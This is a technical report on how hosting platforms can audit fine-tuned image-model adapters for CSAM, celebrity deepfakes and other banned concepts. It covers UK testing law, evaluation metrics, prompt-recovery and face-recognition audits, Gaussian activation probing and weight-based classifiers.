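Britain is trying to make it legal for authorised testers to check whether an AI model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government accepted that existing law either blocked companies from doing these tests or exposed them to serious legal risk. Under its plan, a minister drafts regulations that create a defence for authorised testers, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve them. The minister can then authorise particular organisations, attach conditions and charge fees, and the regulations may make it a crime to break the conditions. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities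 such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The memorandum's definition of testing covers both whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material and whether people could use it to do so. These questions roughly correspond to direct specialisation and capability.

Parliament has passed the testing defence as part of the Crime and Policing Act. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, published in May, describes the defence as a power for the minister to permit relevant organisations to test, so it protects nobody until there are regulations and an authorisation. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also marked the new offence for specialised models (section 72, on CSAM image generators in England and Wales) as "prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force.

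Once the offence takes effect, the defence will matter even to auditors who never generate an image, because the offence covers possession. An organisation that keeps CSAM adapters to train a classifier will need legal cover for them. The factsheet gives possession for testing as an example of what the minister could permit.

### Measuring success

Yuan and colleagues' test on real celebrity adapters from Civitai shows how the usual measures work. They audited each of 174 adapters with ten pictures of the celebrity it was made for and with ten unrelated pictures. Their published percentages correspond exactly to these counts:

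| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with pictures of the adapter's own celebrity | 162 | 12 | 174 |
| Audits with unrelated pictures | 9 | 165 | 174 |

From this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (162 + 165) / 348 = 94.0%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 162 / (162 + 9) = 94.7%.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the audit flags: 162 / 174 = 93.1%.
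- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the audit flags anyway: 9 / 174 = 5.2%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures to a host. If one upload in a hundred contains a banned concept, a program that approves everything is 99% accurate. Precision and recall have to be reported together, because an audit can achieve high precision by flagging very few models, or high recall by flagging nearly all of them. Among the alternatives that Yuan and colleagues tried on their own celebrity models, one had a precision of 100% but found only 6% of the true cases. Another found 98% of them, but its precision was 51%, about what random guessing would achieve when half the cases are positive.

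Most detectors give each model a score, and the auditor flags models that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lets in more false positives. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random model with the concept scores higher than a random model without it. Suppose three models with the concept score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the model with the concept scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC can't be calculated from the table of counts above because the table reflects a single threshold.

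AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives weight to thresholds that no hosting platform would use. A platform that can review only a few flagged models a day needs to know a detector's recall at a very low false positive rate, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at that rate.

### What makes a test convincing

Good test results mean little if the test models are labeled incorrectly. Researchers who train their own models know what went into them. Yuan and colleagues trained 320, and Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 for each of two classes. But such models vary less than real uploads. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained all of theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at rank 64.

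Someone has to guess the labels for real uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues sorted their Civitai adapters into safe and adult ones using metadata, a classifier run on the sample pictures, and user reports, and they warn that many adapters labelled safe are specialised for adult content. When labels are wrong, an audit's correct result can be counted as an error. The team's method flagged a few per cent of the adult adapters as CSAM models, and they could not tell which of these were errors and which were CSAM models that nobody had noticed.

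The negative cases also need to be difficult. Telling a celebrity from unrelated pictures is much easier than telling her from her sister or a co-star in the same film. Yuan and colleagues found that many of their errors involved closely related concepts, such as different characters from *Star Wars* or different works by the same creator. Their headline accuracy would probably have been lower if all the negatives had been this close. For CSAM, the hard negatives are adapters for adult pornography. A detector that only recognises sexual content would score very well if the researchers compared CSAM adapters with landscape adapters.

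A classifier also has to work on adapters from datasets it has never seen. Ordinary cross-validation splits the adapters at random into training and test sets. If fifty adapters come from the same picture collection, some land in each set, and the classifier can score well by recognising the collection. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the models they had trained themselves, holding back all adapters from one safe dataset and one adult dataset for testing. They also checked whether a classifier could tell adapters from two safe datasets apart. If it can do that easily, its success at separating safe from adult adapters may come partly from recognising the datasets. On a real platform, it would make sense to hold out all adapters from some uploaders too, since a classifier could easily learn the habits of the most prolific ones.

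Finally, the test needs a realistic share of positives, or at least a correction for an unrealistic one. Half the cases in the table of counts are positive. If only one in a hundred were, precision would fall from 95% to about 15% with the same recall and false positive rate.

The number of positives matters as well as their share. Suriyakumar and colleagues' method caught all 18 of the CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a method that misses 15% of such adapters would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Their method also caught all 74 of the FLUX adapters, which a method with a 4% miss rate would do about as often.

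## Auditing by descriptions, prompts and generated images

The two simplest ways to find out what an adapter generates are to read the text that comes with it and to generate some images. A host should start with the text, because reading it takes very little time and sometimes reveals the trigger word, which makes it much easier to generate the relevant images.

### Descriptions and file headers

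Africa and colleagues collected the page descriptions and file headers of the 63,288 adapters in their survey, and found that the amount of detail depended mostly on the training software. One popular program, which produced 21% of the adapters, lists in its headers the optimiser, the learning rate, details of the image dataset, and how often each caption and trigger word occurred in training. A second program, which produced 45%, records only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger token. Records for the remaining third varied in detail.

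If the owner of the green teapot had used the first program, a host could probably see from the header that she trained on twenty images, each with "TOK teapot" in its caption. If she had used the second program, the host would find "TOK" but no mention of teapots.

Most of the 100,200 Civitai adapters that Yuan and colleagues surveyed name no trigger word. Many of the triggers that uploaders did provide for models of celebrities, cartoons, games and films were not valid English words. These can still help an auditor, because names such as "Pikachu" aren't English words either, and a name is the most useful trigger an auditor can find. The researchers also used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare each trigger with the model's sample pictures, and many pairs matched poorly. This is more worrying, because an auditor can't tell from such a trigger what images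 it will produce.

The two surveys suggest that a host should read the file header even when the model's page is blank, since about two thirds of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' sample came from software that stores at least a trigger token there. But neither the page nor the header can establish what a model draws. An uploader can edit or delete the header text without changing the pictures, and missing headers are too common to be suspicious. If a header is full of captions with an actress's name, that is good evidence that the adapter depicts her, because an uploader has little reason to invent them. A page description such as "Test model", which appeared on some of the files that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, is no evidence that the adapter is harmless.

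### Generating pictures and judging them

To audit a model by its generated images, an auditor chooses prompts, generates pictures from them, and decides whether the target concept appears. This can be very quick if she knows the trigger. For example, she types "TOK teapot on a beach" and gets a green enamel teapot on a beach. She then runs the base model with the same prompt and the same starting noise. If the base model produces a plain white teapot, the green one came from the adapter.

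Generated images are easier to understand than the evidence from any other kind of audit. A moderator, the uploader or the person who complained can look at an image and disagree with the verdict, which is hard to do with a score computed from a model's internals. Images also show what most complainants care about, which is whether the model can draw them.

The method gets much harder when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, or when there are too many pictures for people to check. Yuan and colleagues tested how well software can handle both problems. They compared three ways of getting prompts from the reference images:

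- **Captioning.** An image-captioning model describes each reference image, and the description becomes the prompt. For a photograph of an actress this might be "a woman in a black dress smiling at the camera".
- **PEZ.** This program searches for a string of tokens that matches a reference image. It treats the prompt as a list of vectors, adjusts them in small steps to improve the match, and keeps replacing them with the vectors of the nearest real tokens, so that the result is something a user could type. Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, describe the goal of the search as the highest CLIP similarity between the prompt and the picture.
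- **UnlearnDiff.** Its developers built it to test models from which someone had tried to remove a concept. It adjusts the prompt to lower the audited model's denoising error on the target picture, mainly at high noise levels, where the prompt has the most influence. It also relies on a separate classifier to decide whether the concept has appeared.

If PEZ scores its prompts with CLIP alone, its search does not use the fine-tuned model. It can then find only words that CLIP already associates with the picture, such as a celebrity's name, and cannot identify "TOK" as a trigger for this particular adapter. UnlearnDiff uses the audited model in its search, so it could in principle find an arbitrary trigger.

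Yuan and colleagues paired each of these methods with two automatic judges. The first was an image classifier, a ConvNeXt network that they trained to recognise the fifty celebrities in the experiment. It was right on 89.2% of ordinary celebrity pictures. The second was CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors in the same space. The judge computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the vector of each candidate name,

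similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and chooses the name with the highest value. CLIP needs no extra training, but it can only recognise people whose names and faces it saw together when its developers trained it. The classifier can learn anyone's face, provided that somebody supplies enough pictures.

### Six combinations on celebrity models

Yuan and colleagues ran all six combinations of the three kinds of prompt and two judges on celebrity models they had trained, with ten reference images per audit. The false positive rates below are calculated from the other figures, which are consistent with 50 audits with the concept and 50 without.

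| Prompts | Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Classifier | 53% | 100% | 6% | 0% | 75 |
| Captions | CLIP | 57% | 64% | 32% | 18% | 76 |
| UnlearnDiff | Classifier | 58% | 55% | 92% | 76% | 2,010 |
| UnlearnDiff | CLIP | 51% | 51% | 98% | 96% | 1,560 |
| PEZ | Classifier | 75% | 75% | 76% | 26% | 1,162 |
| PEZ | CLIP | 59% | 56% | 80% | 62% | 933 |

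Guessing would be right half the time, and only PEZ with the classifier did much better. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which compares denoising errors and generates no pictures, reached 92% on the same models.

Using captions as prompts with the classifier flagged only about three of the 50 models that had learned the celebrity. Captions seldom include the trigger, so the adapter draws some other woman in a black dress. This can explain at most part of the failure, because captions found 60% of the celebrities in models trained with unrelated trigger words. Yuan and colleagues attribute this higher rate to stronger memorisation in those models.

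Captions also did much better on cartoon characters, with a recall of 66% and an accuracy of 79%. Cartoon characters are easier to describe than faces, and the classifier was better at recognising them (98.1%). The cartoon models also had far more training, which makes a concept more likely to appear without its trigger. Each was trained on about 200 images over 50 passes, or roughly 10,000 image views, compared with about 500 for a typical celebrity model.

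Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, provide more evidence that words describe faces badly. They asked 14 widely used image models, most of them commercial, for images of 201 characters, celebrities and logos. An automatic recogniser identified the subject in about 50% of attempts when the prompt included the name, and in 27–28% when it only described the subject's appearance. Celebrities were the hardest category by far. In a set of examples with 56 attempts per subject, half of them without the name, Wonder Woman was recognisable 40 times and the actor Daniel Craig 19 times. A tiara, a golden lasso and a star emblem identify Wonder Woman, but short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw fit many men. Some of the commercial models refused requests, which lowers all these figures, but they refused Wonder Woman more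 often than Craig, so refusals don't explain the gap between the two.

UnlearnDiff failed in the opposite way. With CLIP as judge, it flagged about 49 of the 50 models that had learned the celebrity and about 48 of the 50 that hadn't, so its verdict barely distinguished the two groups. One reason is that a search gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated pictures, and the search stops as soon as the judge accepts one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 40 pictures is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The pictures are also unlike those the judge was trained on. Yuan and colleagues point out that prompt searches often end in unnatural phrases, and that classifiers trained on natural images do poorly on the resulting pictures.

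Some of the false positives may not be errors by every definition. If PEZ finds the name of a star the base model can already draw, the classifier recognises him, and the audit is counted as wrong because that adapter was about someone else. Running every successful prompt on the base model as well would reveal such cases with little extra work. None of the six combinations, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, includes this step, so a careful audit with PEZ could probably do better than the table shows.

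Running time is a harder problem to solve. PEZ with the classifier took 19 minutes to check one model for one person, so checking a single adapter against a list of a thousand celebrities would take nearly two weeks. A host with a long list would do better to generate one set of ordinary portraits, using the adapter's trigger word if the host knows it, and compare them with everyone on the list. This takes a few minutes per adapter, but it works only if the trigger is known or the adapter changes faces even without it.

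### Newer ways to search for prompts

Since PEZ, researchers have developed several better ways to recover a prompt from a picture. Buchnick and colleagues use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to write ten descriptions of the target picture. The image generator makes three pictures from each description, and the program scores them by their similarity to the target. The vision-language model then combines pairs of descriptions, choosing whichever details fit the target better, and sometimes makes further corrections. The program keeps the ten best descriptions each round and returns the best one after five rounds. The search needs the generator's pictures but not its weights.

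On everyday photographs, the method reached a CLIP similarity of 0.83 to the target, against 0.73 for PEZ. Much of the gain came from the vision-language model, since choosing the best of sixty descriptions written all at once reached 0.79. On celebrity faces, PEZ and the best of sixty descriptions both scored 0.64, and the full method scored only 0.69. The comparison is rough because the older methods used different image generators. CLIP similarity is also a loose measure of identity, because images of two different blonde women in similar poses can score high.

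The search took 381 seconds per picture, so ten reference images would take over an hour. A more serious problem is that a vision-language model describes what it sees, so it would have no reason to write "TOK" for a photograph of a teapot. An auditor could add candidate triggers to the first ten prompts, including any from the file header and popular ones such as "sks" and "ohwx", and let the search keep those that work. This seems worth trying, but Buchnick and colleagues tested only an ordinary base model, not adapters with made-up triggers.

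*EDITOR* (2025) also starts from a caption, but it converts the caption into vectors, adjusts those until the model's output resembles the target, and then turns them back into readable text. Searching among vectors is more powerful than searching among words, because vectors can take values that no word has. But a sufficiently free search could mislead an audit by getting a picture of the target from a model that had never learned it. Textual inversion, for example, teaches a model a new object by training only the vector of one invented word, without changing the model's weights. The auditor would therefore have to run the same search on the base model and count the result only if the search succeeds on the adapter and fails on the base.

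The same caution applies to searching for the starting noise. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a prompt alone can't reliably reproduce a given picture, so it recovers both a readable prompt and the noise from which the model would generate the picture. This is useful for reconstructing or editing a picture, but it would be misleading as evidence in an audit, because noise computed from a photograph of a woman's face contains much information about that face. An auditor should start from fresh random noise, so that any likeness has to come from the model and the prompt.

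### Recognising characters and faces

Even with better prompts, an audit fails if the model checking the images can't recognise who is in them. Vision-language models are an attractive alternative to a purpose-built classifier because they can already recognise thousands of characters and public figures. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested several on pictures of five famous characters, including Batman and Super Mario, and on pictures of lookalikes. Human judges decided the ambiguous cases by majority vote. The models missed very few real matches but accepted many lookalikes. GPT-4o, for example, found every picture of Batman, but only 37% of the pictures it labelled as Batman showed him. Giving the models some labelled examples usually raised precision, though in most cases it stayed below 70%.

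Hoag and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 newer open models and 14,809 pictures, of which 8,881 were AI-generated and the rest came from the web. The best model, a version of Qwen3-VL, had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 71.3%, which together imply a precision of about 61% and a recall of about 86%. Its F1 score is a modest improvement on the 63% that a program would get by answering "yes" to every picture.

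These figures are probably too pessimistic for a concept audit. Hoag and colleagues asked each model whether a picture contained any known character, celebrity or logo, but the correct answers recorded whether it contained one particular target. A picture that was meant to show one superhero but came out as another could therefore count as a false positive. When the best model correctly detected a target, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time. An auditor looking for one named person can ignore the other names, which should remove many of the false positives. This doesn't help if the model doesn't know the person's name. Hoag and colleagues warn that their recogniser is likely to do worse on obscure characters and people, and it would have no name for a private individual.

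Face recognition software doesn't have this limitation. It converts any face into a vector, so that two photographs of the same person give similar vectors, and it needs only a photograph of the person to compare with. If a woman complains to a host and supplies a few pictures, face recognition is much more suitable for checking the generated images than CLIP or a classifier that someone would first have to train on her.

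Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, found a way to use face vectors even without a photograph. When a model knows a person's face, it draws nearly the same face every time someone prompts it with the name. When it doesn't know the name, it invents a new face each time. They generate four pictures for a name, compute the face vectors e₁ to e₄, each of length 1, and measure how far they spread around their average ē:

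dispersion = ¼ · Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖² = 1 − ‖ē‖²

The first score is 0 when the four faces are identical and 0.75 when their vectors are completely unrelated. A second score measures how closely the average face resembles the faces the model generates for other names, because unknown names tend to produce similar generic faces.

Alper and colleagues tested the two scores on 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia and on altered versions of their names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Across two versions of SDXL and two of FLUX, the scores separated real from altered names with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. The AUROC rose to 0.84 to 0.95 for the more famous half, whose faces the models are more likely to have learned. The method worked best on the standard SDXL model. The FLUX models and the faster version of SDXL produce less varied images, so even an invented face looks fairly consistent. The method's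 estimates of how closely a generated face matched the real one were also less accurate for women and for Black people. The lower accuracy for women matters for audits because nearly all the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found depict women.

These experiments used base models and real names, but the idea might suit adapters even better. It could help the student whose classmate has trained an adapter on her, even though the host has no pictures of her. The host could generate twenty portraits of "a woman" from the base model, with and without the adapter, and measure whether the adapter's faces are much more alike. If they are, the adapter has probably learned one particular face. The test would miss an adapter that changes faces only when the prompt includes its trigger, and it would also flag adapters for invented characters, whose faces are just as consistent.

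## Measuring a model's internal responses to random noise

An auditor looking for CSAM adapters is usually not allowed to hold reference images for comparison, and is not allowed to generate images to inspect. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed Gaussian probing for such cases. The method starts the adapted model on random noise, records the numbers that pass through the network as it removes the noise, and compares them with recordings from adapters whose content is already known. It tests for direct specialisation, meaning that someone trained the adapter on data from the banned category.

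### From noise to a verdict

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw m random latents, called probes. Each is a grid of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, like the static from which the software starts an ordinary picture.
2. Load the adapter onto its base model and denoise each probe over T steps without a prompt.
3. At every step, copy the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its noise estimate, at one or more chosen layers.
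4. Average the activations over all steps and all probes.
5. Repeat this for many adapters with known labels, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the average.

The first four steps reduce an adapter Δ to a single vector:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) · Σⱼ (1/T) · Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is the j-th probe, and H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ) is the activations at step t when the model with adapter Δ denoises that probe. The vector's length depends on the chosen layer, not on the adapter's rank. The middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net has 1,280 channels, so averaging over image positions as well leaves 1,280 numbers, compared with almost six million in a rank-16 adapter. A host can easily store such vectors for a large collection and can compare a rank-4 adapter directly with a rank-128 one.

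For each class, the linear classifier multiplies every number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. It then chooses the class with the highest total. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 30 denoising steps, the same starting noise for every adapter, and a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, two adapters for the same base model therefore get different vectors only if they change the model differently.

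Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately kept the probes random. Related methods adjust the probes to separate the classes as well as possible, which might well improve the results. For CSAM, such a search could find inputs that make the model generate the material, and the researchers warn that running it might count as intent to generate it.

The method never produces a picture, because it never runs the network that turns latents into images. Vinith Suriyakumar told MIT's news office that the team also never runs the model all the way to the end (Zewe, 2026, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). But the paper describes a run of 30 denoising steps, and an ordinary run of that length ends with a finished latent, which needs only one pass through that network to become a picture.

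This could matter legally. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, report that official guidance in the United States and in England and Wales treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. They discuss this in relation to model weights, but a finished latent is far easier to convert. The British defence for authorised testers might cover such a run, though Mai and colleagues wrote in November that it was not yet operational. A host should take legal advice before running suspect adapters this way. It would also help to know whether activations from the first ten steps, when the latent is still mostly noise, are enough for a verdict.

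### Why noise can reveal what an adapter learned

It may seem strange that static, with no prompt, could reveal anything about an adapter's subject. Suriyakumar and colleagues justify it with a linear approximation. In a single layer, the adapter changes the output from Wx to Wx + BAx, so the change is exactly BAx. Later layers transform this change in more complicated ways, but if the adapter alters the weights only slightly, the change in any activation is still roughly proportional to the change in the weights:

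H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ(ν) · vec(Δ)

The term H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) is the response of the base model alone, and vec(Δ) lists all the weight changes. The Jacobian Jₜ(ν) is a table with one row for each activation and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes as that weight increases. Suppose an activation's entries for two weights are 0.5 and −2, and the adapter raises those weights by 0.02 and 0.01. The activation then changes by 0.5 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.01 = −0.01.

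The Jacobian is a property of the base model, so it's the same for every adapter. Its entries are larger for weights that affect the network's computation more. A classifier that reads an adapter's weights directly has to learn from examples which weights matter, which is hard with few examples and millions of weights. The base model's own response is also the same for every adapter, so the classifier can ignore it, and there is no need to subtract it first.

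The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the noise. The method works only because the network's response to noise is far from linear. If it were linear, the responses to probes ν and −ν would cancel, and the average over many probes would contain no information about how the adapter treats its input.

Another, more concrete explanation is that without a prompt to set the subject, an adapter probably pulls the image towards its training data. With the green teapot's adapter loaded, some runs might drift towards teapots and kitchen tables, and the activations in the later steps would reflect this. Earlier research cited by Suriyakumar and colleagues found that activations in the middle of the U-Net represent high-level properties of the emerging picture, and that changing those activations changes the properties.

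None of this guarantees that harmful adapters will look different from harmless ones. The approximation is good only for small changes, and a strong adapter makes large ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove that the average approaches a fixed value as the number of probes grows. They show that a suitable classifier will then be right if the classes are clearly separated, but whether they are has to be tested by experiment.

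### The controlled study

Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 2,000 adapters of their own, half on ordinary pictures and half on adult pornography. The ordinary pictures came from public collections of photographs and art, including COCO, Flickr30K and WikiArt, and the pornography from three other collections. The researchers used Thorn's detection software to remove any CSAM from all the collections. To prevent the classifier from relying on patterns in how the adapters were trained, they chose each adapter's settings at random: ranks from 4 to 256, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, between 1 and 1,000 training steps, and between 1 and 1,000 pictures.

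The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev with 1,024 probes per adapter. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the adapter weights themselves. An adapter has far too many weights to use directly, so they shrank each layer's weights to 256 numbers by random projection, which multiplies the weights by a random matrix.

When the researchers split the adapters into training and test sets at random, both methods were almost perfect on all three base models. They regard this result as a ceiling, because real uploads vary in many ways that the experiment controlled. In the stricter test, on datasets held out from training, both methods still did well. The projected weights did better than probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, but probing did better on SDXL.

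The researchers picked the number of training steps for each adapter at random from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so about a quarter of the adapters had only a single step of training. These have barely changed and draw practically what the base model draws. If the classifier labels nearly all adapters correctly, it must be right about most of these too, so it is detecting traces of the training data rather than the ability to draw a subject. That fits the definition of direct specialisation, but it means that a flagged adapter may be useless to anyone who downloads it. Such accuracy is surprising after so little training, and a breakdown by number of steps would help to rule out some unintended difference between the two classes.

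Another random choice was whether to train the denoising network (the U-Net), the text encoder or both. Probes in the U-Net alone missed the adapters that changed only the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding measurements from the text encoder raised recall by 28 percentage points and AUROC by 0.067, with smaller gains on the other two base models. A host can't safely skip these measurements, because Africa and colleagues found that 49.5% of the adapters made with the training program that keeps detailed records had a trained text encoder, though probably few of them changed only the text encoder.

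### Content or dataset

Suriyakumar and colleagues prefer probing even for the two base models where the projected weights scored higher. They argue that this advantage comes from dataset identity, meaning the quirks of a particular picture collection.

To test this, they trained classifiers to tell apart adapters trained on two different datasets. Each pair of datasets was either two ordinary collections, two pornographic ones, or one of each. The classifiers should succeed only on the mixed pairs if the method detects only pornographic content, but on all the pairs if it recognises datasets.

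On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing behaved like a content detector. Its AUROC was high on mixed pairs and close to chance within each class. The projected weights could separate datasets whether or not they belonged to the same class. On SDXL, probing seemed to use information about both the content class and the individual dataset, and SDXL was the only base model on which probing beat the projected weights on held-out datasets.

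The pairwise test shows that the projected weights contain information about the dataset, but not that the classifier used this information when it did better on datasets it had never seen. The peculiarities of the training collections should be of little help there unless the unseen collections share them. They might, since there are only three pornographic collections, which may well have similar lighting or picture quality. But the projected weights may also simply contain more information about content. Better support for the researchers' preference comes from their finding that rescaling an adapter's weights caused errors in the weight classifier but not in the probing classifier.

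The near-chance results within a class are also a little odd. An adapter trained on WikiArt's paintings has learned different content from one trained on COCO's everyday photographs, so a method that detects content in general should distinguish them. The reported figures are averages over pairs, so some pairs may still have been easy to separate.

Africa and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on 957 harmless adapters they trained for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven categories, including birds, textures and human faces. They ran 1,024 probes over 30 steps without a prompt. The average AUROC for picking out one category from the rest was 0.986. When the classifier had to name the category, its accuracy averaged about 82% across the categories. Probing can therefore distinguish adapters trained on quite different kinds of content. But each category came from its own dataset, so here too the classifier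 may have been recognising the dataset rather than the content.

Dataset identity can't explain the results of two of their narrower tests, because all the adapters in each test were trained on images from a single collection. In one test, they trained 300 adapters on AI-generated faces, some on adults, some on youths and some on children. Probing distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.967. In the other, with adapters trained on nature photographs of different genera, the AUROC was 0.860. The age result is more relevant, since a CSAM detector has to tell children from adults. But it comes from harmless portraits and doesn't show that the method can recognise age in adapters for sexual content. Africa and colleagues thank Suriyakumar for discussions, so the two teams were in contact, but they used different adapters and different subjects.

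Real uploads are harder to classify. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai and separated adult from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.924 using probing and 0.920 using projected weights. An AUROC of 0.924 means that, given one adult and one ordinary adapter, the classifier rates the ordinary one as more likely to be adult about one time in thirteen. Wrong labels probably account for some of these errors.

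### Results on real CSAM adapters

For the main test, Suriyakumar and colleagues combined the CSAM adapters held by authorised organisations with about a thousand ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. The classifier had to label each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained it on 70% of the adapters, adjusted it using 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%.

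| Base model | Probes per adapter | CSAM adapters detected | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM | Adult adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 18 of 18 | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| SDXL | 512 | 34 of 34 | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 74 of 74 | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The table combines two accounts of the false positives from the paper. According to one passage, the worst errors were on FLUX, where the method flagged more ordinary adapters than adult ones. According to a figure caption, the method flagged 2–4% of the adult adapters and under 1% of the ordinary ones. The under-1% rate covers only the two Stable Diffusion models, so it is compatible with the FLUX result.

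The FLUX result is the more worrying of the two patterns. On FLUX, the detector confused CSAM with landscapes and cartoon characters more often than with adult pornography, the reverse of what one would expect and of what happened on the other base models. The reason is unclear. The researchers could run only four probes on FLUX, because the model is large and security rules limited their work with the CSAM adapters. FLUX also accounted for most of the uploads in Africa and colleagues' survey. At the error rate measured on FLUX, the method would wrongly flag about 420 of every 10,000 ordinary FLUX adapters.

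The projected weights did much worse at separating CSAM adapters from the others, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. This is probably because they give the classifier far more numbers to consider, while it has only a few dozen CSAM examples to learn from. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier had only about a dozen CSAM adapters in each round of training. Probing's most impressive result is that it succeeded with so few, since CSAM adapters that researchers can lawfully study will probably always be scarce.

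Zewe reports that the method identified CSAM models with "100 percent accuracy", but the 100% figure is its recall, and it also flagged some adapters that were probably harmless. The paper describes the results as "evidence of separability under the current data conditions" and does not claim near-perfect detection in deployment. The method easily distinguished the researchers' three groups of adapters, but it may not distinguish other groups as easily.

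The samples are small, so luck could affect the results. A detector that misses about 8% of CSAM adapters for SDXL would still catch all 34 roughly one time in twenty. This estimate assumes that the adapters are independent. If one person made ten of them from the same pictures, they should count as little more than one example. For good reasons, Suriyakumar and colleagues don't reveal how they obtained or verified the adapters, so outsiders can't check whether the adapters are independent.

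The most serious doubt is that the CSAM adapters came from different sources than the others, and a larger sample from the same sources would not resolve it. People who make CSAM adapters may use different training software, settings or variants of the base model, and a classifier could succeed by detecting any of these differences. The controlled study suggests that probing is less likely than projected weights to rely on them, but it can't rule that out here. To rule it out, a test would need to show that the classifier still separates CSAM adapters from ordinary and adult ones when all of them come from the same sources.

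The researchers presumably also used different machines for the CSAM and Civitai adapters, because the CSAM adapters never left the authorised organisations. Rounding differs slightly between machines. If one machine processed all the CSAM adapters and another all the rest, these differences would be linked to the class of an adapter, contrary to what the researchers argue. The effect is probably too small to matter, and running a few dozen Civitai adapters on both machines would show whether it is.

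### What it costs to run

Zewe's article calls the technique scalable and relatively inexpensive. The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of probes. With 512 probes and 30 steps, each adapter takes 15,360 passes through the network. An ordinary 30-step Stable Diffusion picture takes about 60 passes, because the software makes two noise estimates per step, one with the prompt and one without. Auditing an adapter therefore takes as much computation as generating about 256 pictures. If a machine needs two seconds per picture, it would need about eight and a half minutes per adapter, and a host with 200,000 new adapters a month would need about 40 machines.

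Far fewer probes may be enough. The FLUX test used four probes, or 120 passes, and still detected every CSAM adapter. Suriyakumar and colleagues averaged random subsets of their probes and found that a classifier couldn't tell one subset's averages from another's, whatever the subset size. A host could reasonably run a few probes on each upload and several hundred only on adapters that look suspicious, but it would first have to check how many CSAM adapters the shorter test misses.

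Labelled examples are harder to obtain than computing time. Activations from SDXL and FLUX are not comparable, so each base model needs its own classifier and its own set of known CSAM adapters. When a company releases a new base model, no such adapters exist yet, so the method can't work until authorised organisations have collected some. Offenders could use the new model in the meantime.

Each new architecture also needs its own choice of layers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers began with the middle of the U-Net, but no single layer was best by every measure, and combining the classifiers from several layers improved the results. FLUX has no middle block, so they took one layer from each third of the transformer, for both the image and the text. The exact method of combining the layers made little difference. The host would have to find suitable layers for a future architecture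 by experiment, which again requires labelled adapters.

The method also detects only the categories it has learned. Mai and colleagues list detecting adapters for a specific individual as an open problem, along with other kinds of fine-tuned model and deliberate evasion. They propose studying whether activations carry enough information about a person's identity to support a moderation decision. Labelled examples are easier to obtain for an adult who complains to a host than for CSAM. With her consent, the host could train a few dozen adapters on ordinary photographs of her, at about 15 minutes each, and use them to teach a classifier to recognise adapters of her from their activations. The host would then have to test whether the classifier can distinguish her from other people who look like her.

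## Reading the concept from an adapter's weights

Gaussian probing runs the base model many times for every adapter. Working directly from the adapter's weights, without running the model, takes much less compute. Two papers from 2024 showed that this could work, one with faces and the other with painting styles.

### Predicting a face from a file

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, trained 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and the prompt at random. They then trained neural networks to predict five yes-or-no attributes of the celebrity, such as facial hair, from an adapter's weights. The best network was right 91.3% of the time on adapters not used in its training.

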